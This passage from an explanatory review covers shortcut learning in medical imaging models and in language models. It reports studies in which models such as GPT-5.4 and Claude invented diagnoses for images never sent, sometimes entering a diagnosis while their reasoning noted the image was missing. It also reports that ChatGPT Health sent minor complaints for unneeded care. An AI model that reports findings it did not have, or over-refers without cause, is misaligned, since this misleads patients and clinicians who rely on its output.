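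However, the correlation for acne (0.18) is nearly as large as the one the researchers interpret as a shortcut in the original effusion data (0.22). The two fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% significance threshold, but they are too similar to show that the models work differently. The P values also depend on how many versions the researchers trained. With 500 versions instead of 125, a correlation of 0.18 would have been highly significant without any new patients. The biased effusion data and the enlarged-heart model provide much stronger evidence.

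Brown and colleagues say the test shows only whether a shortcut is present, not how much harm it does. It can also mislead if the versions do not cover a wide range of encoding strengths or if some groups are too small to measure the gap reliably. Reversing the age signal can also remove useful information about the disease. In the original effusion data, the versions that encoded age less strongly had a slightly smaller gap but also a lower AUC.

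Their definition of a shortcut is broader than the usual one. Age is a real risk factor for many diseases, so a link between age and effusion may not be spurious. They still count any effect of age as a shortcut if it changes the gap without making the model considerably more accurate. This includes cases where a model gives too much weight to a genuine risk factor and too little to the visible signs of disease. Such a model might miss a large effusion in a 25-year-old because few patients of that age have one. That would be an obvious error if any clinician could see the fluid.

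### Other causes of a gap between groups

A model can perform worse in one group even if it does not encode group membership. Suppose it detects 90% of large effusions and 60% of small ones in every group. If 80% of the effusions in group A are large, its sensitivity there is 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84%. If only 40% are large in group B, its sensitivity there is 72%. The gap of 12 percentage points comes entirely from disease severity and would disappear if researchers compared effusions of the same size.

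Brown and colleagues list several such causes, including differences in how a disease looks, too few examples, unreliable labels, and poor or missing data. Differences in prevalence can also create a gap on some measures. Each cause should leave different evidence.

| Cause | How it creates a gap | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or appearance | One group has more cases that are hard to see. | The gap disappears among patients with equally visible disease. |
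| Label quality | The recorded diagnoses are wrong more often in one group. | The gap shrinks when experts relabel the images without knowing the group or the model's output. |
| Prevalence | Where the disease is rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct. | The share of correct alarms differs, but sensitivity and specificity do not. |
| Few examples | The model has seen too few patients from one group, or too few of them with the disease. | The gap shrinks as researchers add such patients to the training data. |
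| Image quality | One group more often has blurred images or images from portable machines. | The gap disappears among images of similar quality from the same type of machine. |

Few of these tests can identify the cause on their own. For example, adding older acne patients to the training data would provide more examples of acne in older skin, but it would also weaken the link between acne and youth. If the model improved, its earlier errors could have come from too few examples or from a shortcut. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding older patients with and without acne in proportions that keep the link the same. Several causes can also occur together, and Brown and colleagues point out that finding a shortcut does not rule out the others.

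### Removing an age shortcut from a heart-failure model

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut and then tried to remove it. They used X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a US hospital. At least two clinicians had judged whether each patient had heart failure. In the training data, they made heart failure correlate perfectly with being 63 or older, so a model could get every training case right by recognising age. In the test set of 111 patients, age and heart failure were unrelated.

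A network trained in the usual way had an AUC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) on the test set. The researchers then used a different procedure:

1. They trained a network on two large public chest X-ray datasets.
2. They trained it further to recognise pneumonia in patients from their own hospital, using data in which pneumonia was not linked to age.
3. They froze everything except the final layer and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data.

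The AUC rose to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The frozen part of the network had learned features that help recognise pneumonia, such as fluid in the lungs. The final layer could only combine those features, so it had little opportunity to learn a new way of recognising age.

Part of the improvement probably came from the extra training data, because the network that scored 0.66 was not trained on the public X-rays. But using those X-rays without the pneumonia step helped less than using them with it. The successful model's scores were also less predictive of the patient's age group, which suggests that the model relied less on age.

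The method needs a related disease that does not have the same link to age as heart failure, but it does not need a measure of how strong that link is. In one experiment, the researchers blurred some images slightly more than others and linked the amount of blur to heart failure. When they also linked it strongly to pneumonia, most of the method's advantage disappeared for the two kinds of blur that a network could easily recognise. Researchers can only check that a second disease is free of the link if they know which feature to check.

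In one experiment, a network could recognise pacemakers with an AUC of 0.97, but linking pacemakers to heart failure in the training data unexpectedly did not make the heart-failure model measurably worse. This suggests that a visible and useful cue does not always become a shortcut, although the estimate was imprecise because only 9% of patients had a pacemaker.

### Corrections that did not carry over to new hospitals

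A correction may also work only where the developers tested it. In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied demographic shortcuts in models for X-rays, skin images and eye images, including chest X-rays from six datasets. They found that algorithms could correct the shortcuts and reduce the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on that data were often not the best at new sites. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to have smaller gaps at the new sites.

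This is consistent with the distinction between encoding and use. A model might encode age without harm at one hospital, but it can still use that information in its diagnoses, and the effect can change in a different patient population. A small gap in the original test set is therefore not enough evidence that a correction will work elsewhere.

### Newer methods

Two recent studies tested methods for removing known demographic shortcuts from effusion models. Both used Stanford's CheXpert dataset and made the shortcuts artificially strong. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) linked effusion to both sex and age in 90% of its training images. Müller and Berens linked it only to sex, in 95% of theirs. Each team then tested its models on "inverted" data, where the links were reversed, so relying on them would usually give the wrong answer.

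The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often. If 95 images in 100 follow the pattern and five do not, each exception has to appear 19 times as often as each of the other images to cancel the link. Rebalancing requires a record of the characteristic for every image, and it is impossible without exceptions, as in Jabbour and colleagues' training data.

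The more elaborate methods split the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the characteristic, and penalise overlap between them. MIMM-X measures the overlap as mutual information, which is zero only if one part reveals nothing about the other. Müller and Berens compared this approach with several alternatives.

| Method | Fay and colleagues: accuracy with the training pattern | Fay and colleagues: accuracy, inverted | Müller and Berens: AUC, inverted |
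|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.6% | 42.6% | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 77.7% | 70.3% | 0.84 |
| Minimising mutual information | 86.3% (MIMM-X) | 70.4% (MIMM-X) | 0.85 |

On inverted data, the elaborate methods were hardly better than rebalancing. Fay and colleagues treat a model as having avoided the shortcut if its accuracy doesn't drop between the two kinds of test data. Rebalancing did better by that standard, since its accuracy fell by 7 percentage points and MIMM-X's fell by 16. Fay and colleagues argue that rebalancing takes more computing because it enlarges the training set. Müller and Berens found the reverse, as training took about two minutes with rebalancing and 52 with minimising mutual information.

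The uncorrected results may overstate how badly an ordinary model would do. In both studies, even the uncorrected network learned to predict the misleading characteristics alongside the disease, which could have made it easier for the network to use them. Sex and disease are also rarely linked as strongly as 90% or 95% in hospitals, although some COVID-19 datasets had an equally strong link between the diagnosis and the source of the image.

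Müller and Berens also tested how well a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for effusion. It was right 85% of the time without correction, 67% after rebalancing, and 52%, close to chance, when mutual information was minimised. The two corrected models did almost equally well on inverted data, so much of the information about sex that remained after rebalancing apparently had little effect on the diagnosis.

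### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Correcting one shortcut can leave another in place. An earlier version of MIMM-X could handle only one misleading characteristic. When Fay and colleagues used it on the data with links to both sex and age, its accuracy on inverted images was 51.0%, about the same as guessing. The new version handles both, but the developers still have to specify them in advance. Müller and Berens likewise note that removing a known shortcut does not rule out others, and that a model may switch to a different one.

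*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) presents a method that reduces a model's dependence on a misleading feature. A "teacher" network is first trained on a small set of images without the feature, in most experiments 20% of the data. A "student" network then learns from the remaining images, which do contain it. Training penalises the student when its provisional diagnosis differs from the teacher's at any of several stages of processing. The method doesn't require labels for the misleading feature in the student's images.

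The researchers tested this with artificial features, not demographic ones. In one experiment, they added faint noise to chest X-rays so that the noise perfectly predicted pneumothorax in the student model's training data. They then tested the models on X-rays without added noise.

| Model | AUC, Stanford | AUC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, images with noise | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Student guided by the teacher | 0.74 | 0.73 |
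| Ordinary training, images without noise | 0.75 | 0.74 |

On images without noise, the student model did almost as well as a model trained without noise, including at a hospital that supplied no training data. It did less well on images with noise, where its sensitivity differed by 38 percentage points depending on whether the noise matched the pattern from training. The difference was 100 points for the ordinary model and 13 for the model trained without noise.

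Choosing the teacher's images still requires knowing what to exclude. Boland and colleagues call their original images clean because they contain no artificial noise. But these are CheXpert images of pneumothorax, and many pneumothorax patients in that dataset already have a chest drain. Unless the researchers also excluded or balanced the drains, the teacher could have learned to rely on them and passed that reliance on to the student.

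## Language models on everyday medical questions

Most of the models described so far were built for a narrow medical task, whereas large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are general systems, and many also accept images. People ask them whether a sore throat needs a doctor or what a mole might be, often with no clinician to check the answer. The models can fail on easy questions too, and they can answer a question about an X-ray correctly by using cues in the question's wording instead of the image.

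### How urgently ChatGPT Health sent patients to a doctor

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, on 7 January 2026. Two to four days later, when it ran on GPT-5 mini, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had reassured or alarmed the patient, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. These four details had two options each, which made 16 conditions for each of the 60 versions and 960 responses in total. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from A (stay at home)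 to D (go to the emergency department now).

Three physicians independently set the correct level for 60 case descriptions, using published guidelines. This table covers the 30 descriptions for which they accepted only one level.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
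| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses, shown in the last row). Those responses cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers later added four classic emergencies.

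| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six conditions, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Both 17% and 52% depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the service would miss an emergency in practice. The *Peer Review File* (2026) adds that they tested the classic emergencies on 27 January, when OpenAI might already have changed the system. One reviewer objected that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if details such as race hardly affect the advice. In the asthma results, for example, 28 of 32 responses contained the same mistake.

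### Which of the failures were on ordinary cases

ChatGPT Health's clearest error involved a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes whose blood tests met the diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis, which is by definition an emergency. ChatGPT Health named the condition in its explanations but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in five of 16 responses. It did not make this mistake when the blood tests were missing. Several explanations called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine reassuring, so these accurate but less important results may have led it to recommend less urgent care. Four of the five errors were for Black patients, but with eight responses per group, chance could easily produce that difference (P = 0.28).

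The asthma case is less clear. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief, and had slightly raised carbon dioxide, which together with his other results can signal approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's explanation included the carbon dioxide but gave more weight to his ability to speak in full sentences. If that explanation reflects how it reached its advice, the error did not come from a shortcut, because the ability to speak is a real sign of how severe an attack is. The Adelaide hip detector may also have given too much weight to one genuine sign. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in such a case, but a clinician in a later retest did not agree that it had to be an emergency, so the error does not count as obvious.

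The most ordinary cases in the study needed no doctor. Its supplement lists four: a sore throat, harmless extra heartbeats, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health's responses to these cases were right 66% of the time when it had test results and 5% when it did not. For the sore throat, it never recommended more care than needed when the patient had a negative strep test, but without that result it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 responses.

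Most of this advice was overcautious but not absurd. A doctor who could not examine the patient might also want to see someone with visible bleeding, and the system sent none of these patients to the emergency department. The sore throat advice is the most likely to be an obvious error, because clinicians see so many sore throats, but even there a throat swab would be reasonable.

Irrelevant remarks by friends and relatives affected the advice only in borderline cases, where the physicians had accepted two levels. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in eight of 240 without one. The study's abstract attributes the shifts to people who played symptoms down, but some of the remarks raised false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range, so the remarks rarely made the advice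 wrong.

The researchers also checked when the service displayed a banner with a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no blood tests and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Blood tests have no bearing on whether such a patient should see a crisis number, so the missing banner is an obvious error. The results don't point to a simple rule, however, because for another patient the banner appeared more often with test results (16 of 16) than without them (7 of 16), and for most of the seven patients it never appeared.

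### Whether the answer format caused the failures

In each prompt, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose exactly one letter and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer of the study wrote that real patients would not send such prompts and suggested letting the system answer freely. The researchers kept the letter format because it made the answers easy to score, and listed it as a limitation.

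In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. They gave the same 60 case descriptions, without the variations in race and other details, to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used both the original prompts and versions rewritten in a patient's own words, and asked for either a letter or free text. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters. The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department, with both counts where the two converting models disagreed.

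| Case | Original prompt, letter | Patient's words, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's words, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
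| **Under-triage rate** | **16.7%** | **20.8%** | **35.4%** | **50.0%** |

The advice was mostly better than the letters in the last column suggest, although that column appears to replicate the 52%. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scale has no letter for "today", so the two models that converted the answers to letters often chose C, "within 24–48 hours". Because the answers did not fit the scale, these two models disagreed widely. In one format, one of them counted one of six answers as an emergency referral, and the other counted five of the same six.

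Free text can also raise the score. In an earlier experiment with an asthma scenario of their own, the researchers found that GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter but in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0 and 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. Accuracy over all 60 case descriptions varied much less than the results on these single cases, from 78.7% to 84.4% across the four formats.

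The retest shows that the 52% figure is not a stable property of language models, but it does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because it was unavailable in their region. In the ketoacidosis case that included test results, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in all 42 responses, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 11 of 16. ChatGPT Health's smaller underlying model or the way OpenAI had set up the product could explain the difference. The evidence that the free-text advice was safe is also weak. One physician reviewed only 23 answers and rated 20 of them safe, and the two models that converted the answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested.

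An answer that changes with the format is unstable, but the change does not show that the model relied on a shortcut, or misleading feature. Researchers can look for shortcuts by removing the evidence that the model is supposed to use.

### Diagnoses of images that nobody had sent

A model that receives an image and a question can base its answer on either. If the image is missing, any pattern in the answers must come from the question or from what the model learned in training. The Mount Sinai researchers used similar logic when they predicted hip fractures from data about hospital processes alone.

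In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI scan or a skin mole. The user claimed to have attached one image but had attached none. Twelve versions of the prompt also gave an age (32 or 65), a sex and a race (white, Black or brown), and a thirteenth gave none of these. Each model answered every version 100 times for each image type, for a total of 11,700 responses. The models had to fill in a form but could leave the diagnosis blank.

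According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, three models invented a diagnosis an average of 18% of the time. The rates in the paper imply that GPT-5.4 did so in nearly half of its 3,900 responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in less than 1%, so GPT-5.4 accounts for about nine in ten of the invented diagnoses.

The diagnoses depended heavily on the profile. This table shows GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for some of the profiles and how many times it occurred in 100 responses.

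| Stated profile | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pneumonia (7) | Meningioma (1) | Harmless mole (16) |
| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax (54) | Multiple sclerosis (70) | Harmless mole (47) |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis (77) | Neurosarcoidosis (34) | Harmless mole (43) |
| White man, 65 | COPD (41) | Glioma (63) | Melanoma (40) |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis (34) | Meningioma (61) | Seborrhoeic keratosis (47) |

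Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that usually affects the lungs, and neurosarcoidosis is sarcoidosis of the nervous system. COPD is a chronic lung disease, meningioma and glioma are tumours, and seborrhoeic keratosis is a harmless growth.

Claude refused to diagnose most profiles, but it named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses to a 65-year-old white man with a mole. Vohra measured such changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common:

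JSD = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)], where H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

P is the distribution of Claude's answers without the profile, Q is the distribution with it, M is their average, and H measures how spread out a distribution is. Without the profile, Claude always refused, so H(P) = 0. With the profile, it answered "melanoma" 94% of the time and refused 6% of the time, so H(Q) = 0.327. M is 47% melanoma and 53% refusal, so H(M) = 0.997. The divergence is therefore 0.997 − 0.327/2 = 0.83. Rewording the request while keeping the profile changed Claude's answers by at most 0.08.

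In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude noted in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A person reading the whole response might notice the problem, but hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would record a suspected melanoma.

Some of the associations are medically real. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra points out that the experiment cannot distinguish bias from a correct estimate of how common each disease is. But both diseases are rare. Sarcoidosis affects 10 to 60 people in 100,000, according to The National, and fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes cancerous. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 responses. This does not necessarily mean it gave the disease a 77% probability, because a model that always gives its best guess would give the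 same answer every time. For a 32-year-old with no stated symptoms, however, the best guess would be a normal X-ray.

Claude's answers depended on the prompt's wording as well as the patient's demographics. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude's melanoma diagnoses for the 65-year-old white man dropped from 94 to zero. The same change hardly affected how often GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent diagnosis for a 65-year-old brown woman (62 and 65 times out of 100). The claim that an image was attached may have made all three models more likely to answer, and Claude, unlike the other two, could not use extended reasoning.

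Inventing a diagnosis for a missing image is an obvious error, since any clinician would ask for the image. The error is weaker evidence about how models behave when they have the image. A model that guesses sarcoidosis from a patient's stated race may still read the lungs correctly on a real X-ray, just as an X-ray model can encode race without using it for a diagnosis.

### Medical test scores without the images

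The same method can show how much of a model's score on a medical test depends on the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six standard tests, three of them medical. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy. On 200 separate questions about missing images, the models tested, which also included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, confidently described the images more than 60% of the time on average.

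Part of the accuracy that remains is legitimate, because a question may mention symptoms, such as a fever and a cough, that a doctor would also use to diagnose pneumonia. For a stricter test, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows GPT-5's results.

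| Questions | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, all | Image removed | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| JAMA, all | Image removed | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM, 175 that need the image | Image removed | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, without images | Options reordered | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, without images | All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 37.7% | 20.0% |
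| The same 175, with images | All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| NEJM, 40 others chosen by hand | Image swapped to make another option correct | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Replacing the wrong options gave the best evidence of a shortcut. The text of these questions contained almost no medical clues, yet without the images GPT-5 scored well above chance until the familiar wrong options were replaced. It must have been using the options, perhaps because its training data included the questions or because it had learned which answers tend to appear together. With the images, the same change made the questions easier, so GPT-5 was also using visual information.

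The reordering result is weaker evidence of a shortcut and looks more like instability. Without the images, reordering the options lowered accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%. That is a difference of ten questions out of 175, and a model's answers can vary by that much from one run to the next. With the images, reordering raised accuracy from 66.3% to 70.9%.

Gu and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy after swapping images as a sign that models had memorised links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and got nearly all of the swapped questions wrong. GPT-5 got about half of them right, so it often responded to the new image. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

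A low score on such a test can reflect refusals to answer rather than incompetence. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often declined to answer, as a careful clinician would.

A model can do well on a medical image test without seeing any images if the questions contain enough textual clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, the model outperformed all the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its correct answers came from patterns in the questions. This is strong evidence of a flaw in the test, but it does not show that the image models relied on the same patterns, because they had not trained on the questions in this way.

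On image questions presented without the image, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given only the question. Test designers often use such guesses to find questions that a model can answer without the image, so they may miss some.

Asadi and colleagues proposed deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Every model got the remaining questions wrong from the text alone, so the procedure probably selects questions with misleading wording. The score on these questions therefore understates how well a model reads images, and the researchers recommend using it only to compare the models used in the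 filtering.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses two language models that receive only the text as a baseline for five models that also receive chest X-rays.

Adding an image can also mislead a model. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three leading models on synthetic clinical photographs paired with X-rays. The models sometimes invented findings in the photograph that fit the diagnosis suggested by the X-ray. Testing the models on each kind of image separately would not have revealed this error.

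### Changes in wording that leave the medicine the same

A model also needs to cope with patients' messages, which are messier than exam questions. In 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the clinical content. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, were about 7–9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home when given the altered messages.

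Random instability would shift some recommendations towards more care and others towards less. A shift mainly towards less care suggests that the models treated writing style as a sign of a less serious problem. That would be a shortcut if it came from a link between style and severity in their training data, but the experiment did not examine that data.

In a 2025 study of 68 multiple-choice questions, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that works out the diagnosis first should choose the new option when the diagnosis isn't listed, but one that picks the most familiar option will choose a wrong answer.

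But the new questions may also be harder, because to choose "None of the other answers" a model has to reject every other option, whereas before it only had to recognise the best one. People may find this harder too, so testing doctors on both versions would show how much of the drop is specific to the models. The result shows that the original scores partly depended on recognising the right option, but it does not identify a particular misleading cue.

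The retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues offers some evidence on newer models. When the six models had to answer with a letter, rewriting the cases in a patient's words did not reduce accuracy, which was 84.4% on the rewrites and 81.8% on the original prompts. A physician had checked that the rewrites kept the facts and the urgency. The original prompts also differed slightly in the answer they required, which included an explanation and a confidence score. The rewrites did not test typing errors, so they do not show whether the newer models still have the problem that Gourabathina and colleagues found.

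### Accurate models and the people who use them

Language models can answer medical questions very well. In an April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, the best models gave the correct final diagnosis in more than 90% of cases. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's medical advice service. Both models sent all five emergencies in the test to the emergency department, including a stroke, sepsis and an ectopic pregnancy. The symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye, for which it recommended a call with a nurse. Five cases are too few to show that the models are safer, but the result is consistent with ChatGPT Health's perfect record on classic emergencies.

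Written cases include information that a real patient may leave out. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own, but was much less accurate when real people supplied the information. Some users left out details or misunderstood the answer, and the model sometimes focused on a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms.

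A correct answer also has to change what the user decides. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people judged how urgent a case was before and after using ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after). With ChatGPT, they recognised more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%), although this could be due to chance. They recognised fewer of the cases that needed no doctor (8.1%, down from 16.3%). ChatGPT Health made the same kind of mistake with minor complaints.

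The results may be better when the user is a clinician. In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool based on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who did not. Patients in the two groups did not differ clearly in how they said they felt afterwards.

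## Tests that show whether an error came from a shortcut

When a model misses a plainly displaced fracture, the error alone does not show why. The model may have relied on a shortcut, its training data may have included too few fractures of that shape, its operating point may not suit the hospital's machines, or the software may have received a damaged file. The miss may even be a chance result of training that another model trained the same way would not repeat. Several tests help to separate these causes.

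| Test | What it can establish about a wrong output |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of the image the score is sensitive to |
| Counterfactual image | Whether changing one feature changes the score |
| Control outcome | Whether the images contain non-medical cues that a model could use |
| Retraining with different random seeds | Whether other copies of the model make the same error |
| Warning for unfamiliar or uncertain cases | Whether the software could have flagged the error |

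Matched test sets and shortcut testing compare groups of patients, so they can show that a model relies on a shortcut but not that the shortcut caused a particular miss.

### How saliency maps work

The simplest saliency map shows how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Here x is the image and f(x) is the score. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the effects as a blank image gradually changes into the real one. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and highlights larger regions.

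Gradient-based saliency maps can miss a feature that matters. Suppose a model's score is the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a is 1 if the X-ray shows a hospital marker, b is 1 if it shows a fracture, and each is 0 otherwise. When both are present, a small change in either leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero for both. Yet the marker alone would have produced the same score.

A map also shows where the model is sensitive but not what it detects there. If a map highlights the hip, the model could be responding to the fracture or to the sharpness of the image. The highlighted location can also be misleading. *Beyond Classification* describes a transformer that classified breast ultrasound images reliably while its map highlighted areas outside the lesion. The map measured how similar each patch was to the model's summary of the whole image. Patches in a transformer exchange information,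 so a patch outside the lesion may carry information about the lesion.

### Whether saliency maps reveal unsuspected shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested saliency maps on models with shortcuts the researchers had planted. One task was to estimate a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to all training images of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to "pre-puberty". For comparison, they used a normal model that hardly reacted to the tag.

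They then compared the maps using a measure of visual similarity. Unrelated images score close to 0, and identical ones score 1.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
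| The two models, on X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a suspected shortcut if the tag is in the image. But the values in the second row are not much lower, so the maps also highlighted the tag in a model that did not use it. Someone who saw such a map could easily conclude that a sound model was using a shortcut. When the planted feature was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps were unreliable even for people who knew what to look for.

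The third row represents a tester who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this tester. But by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods produced different maps for the two models. A hospital could make little use of this difference because it has no normal version of its model for comparison. Two separately trained networks may also produce different maps when neither uses a shortcut.

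The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for a model that relied on a planted shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Participants not warned about shortcuts | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
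| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more cautious, but only those who had been warned and saw the concept test tended to reject the flawed model. That test measures how strongly a named concept, such as a tag, affects the output, so someone has to think of the concept first. Warned participants who saw the most influential training images gave both the flawed model and a normal one a median rating of 3, so the images did not help them tell the two apart. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a 4 and the flawed model a 3, which was still not a rejection.

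*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may be effective even when nobody knows about the shortcut. Whichever scoring method is right, it is safer to use an explanation map to identify possible shortcuts than to prove that the model used one.

### Comparing maps across models

A newer method, OSCAR, replaces the inspection of single maps with a statistical comparison. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models for pleural effusion, with the patient's sex as the possible shortcut. OSCAR uses three models: the one under test, one trained to recognise sex, and an effusion model trained on data in which sex and effusion are unrelated.

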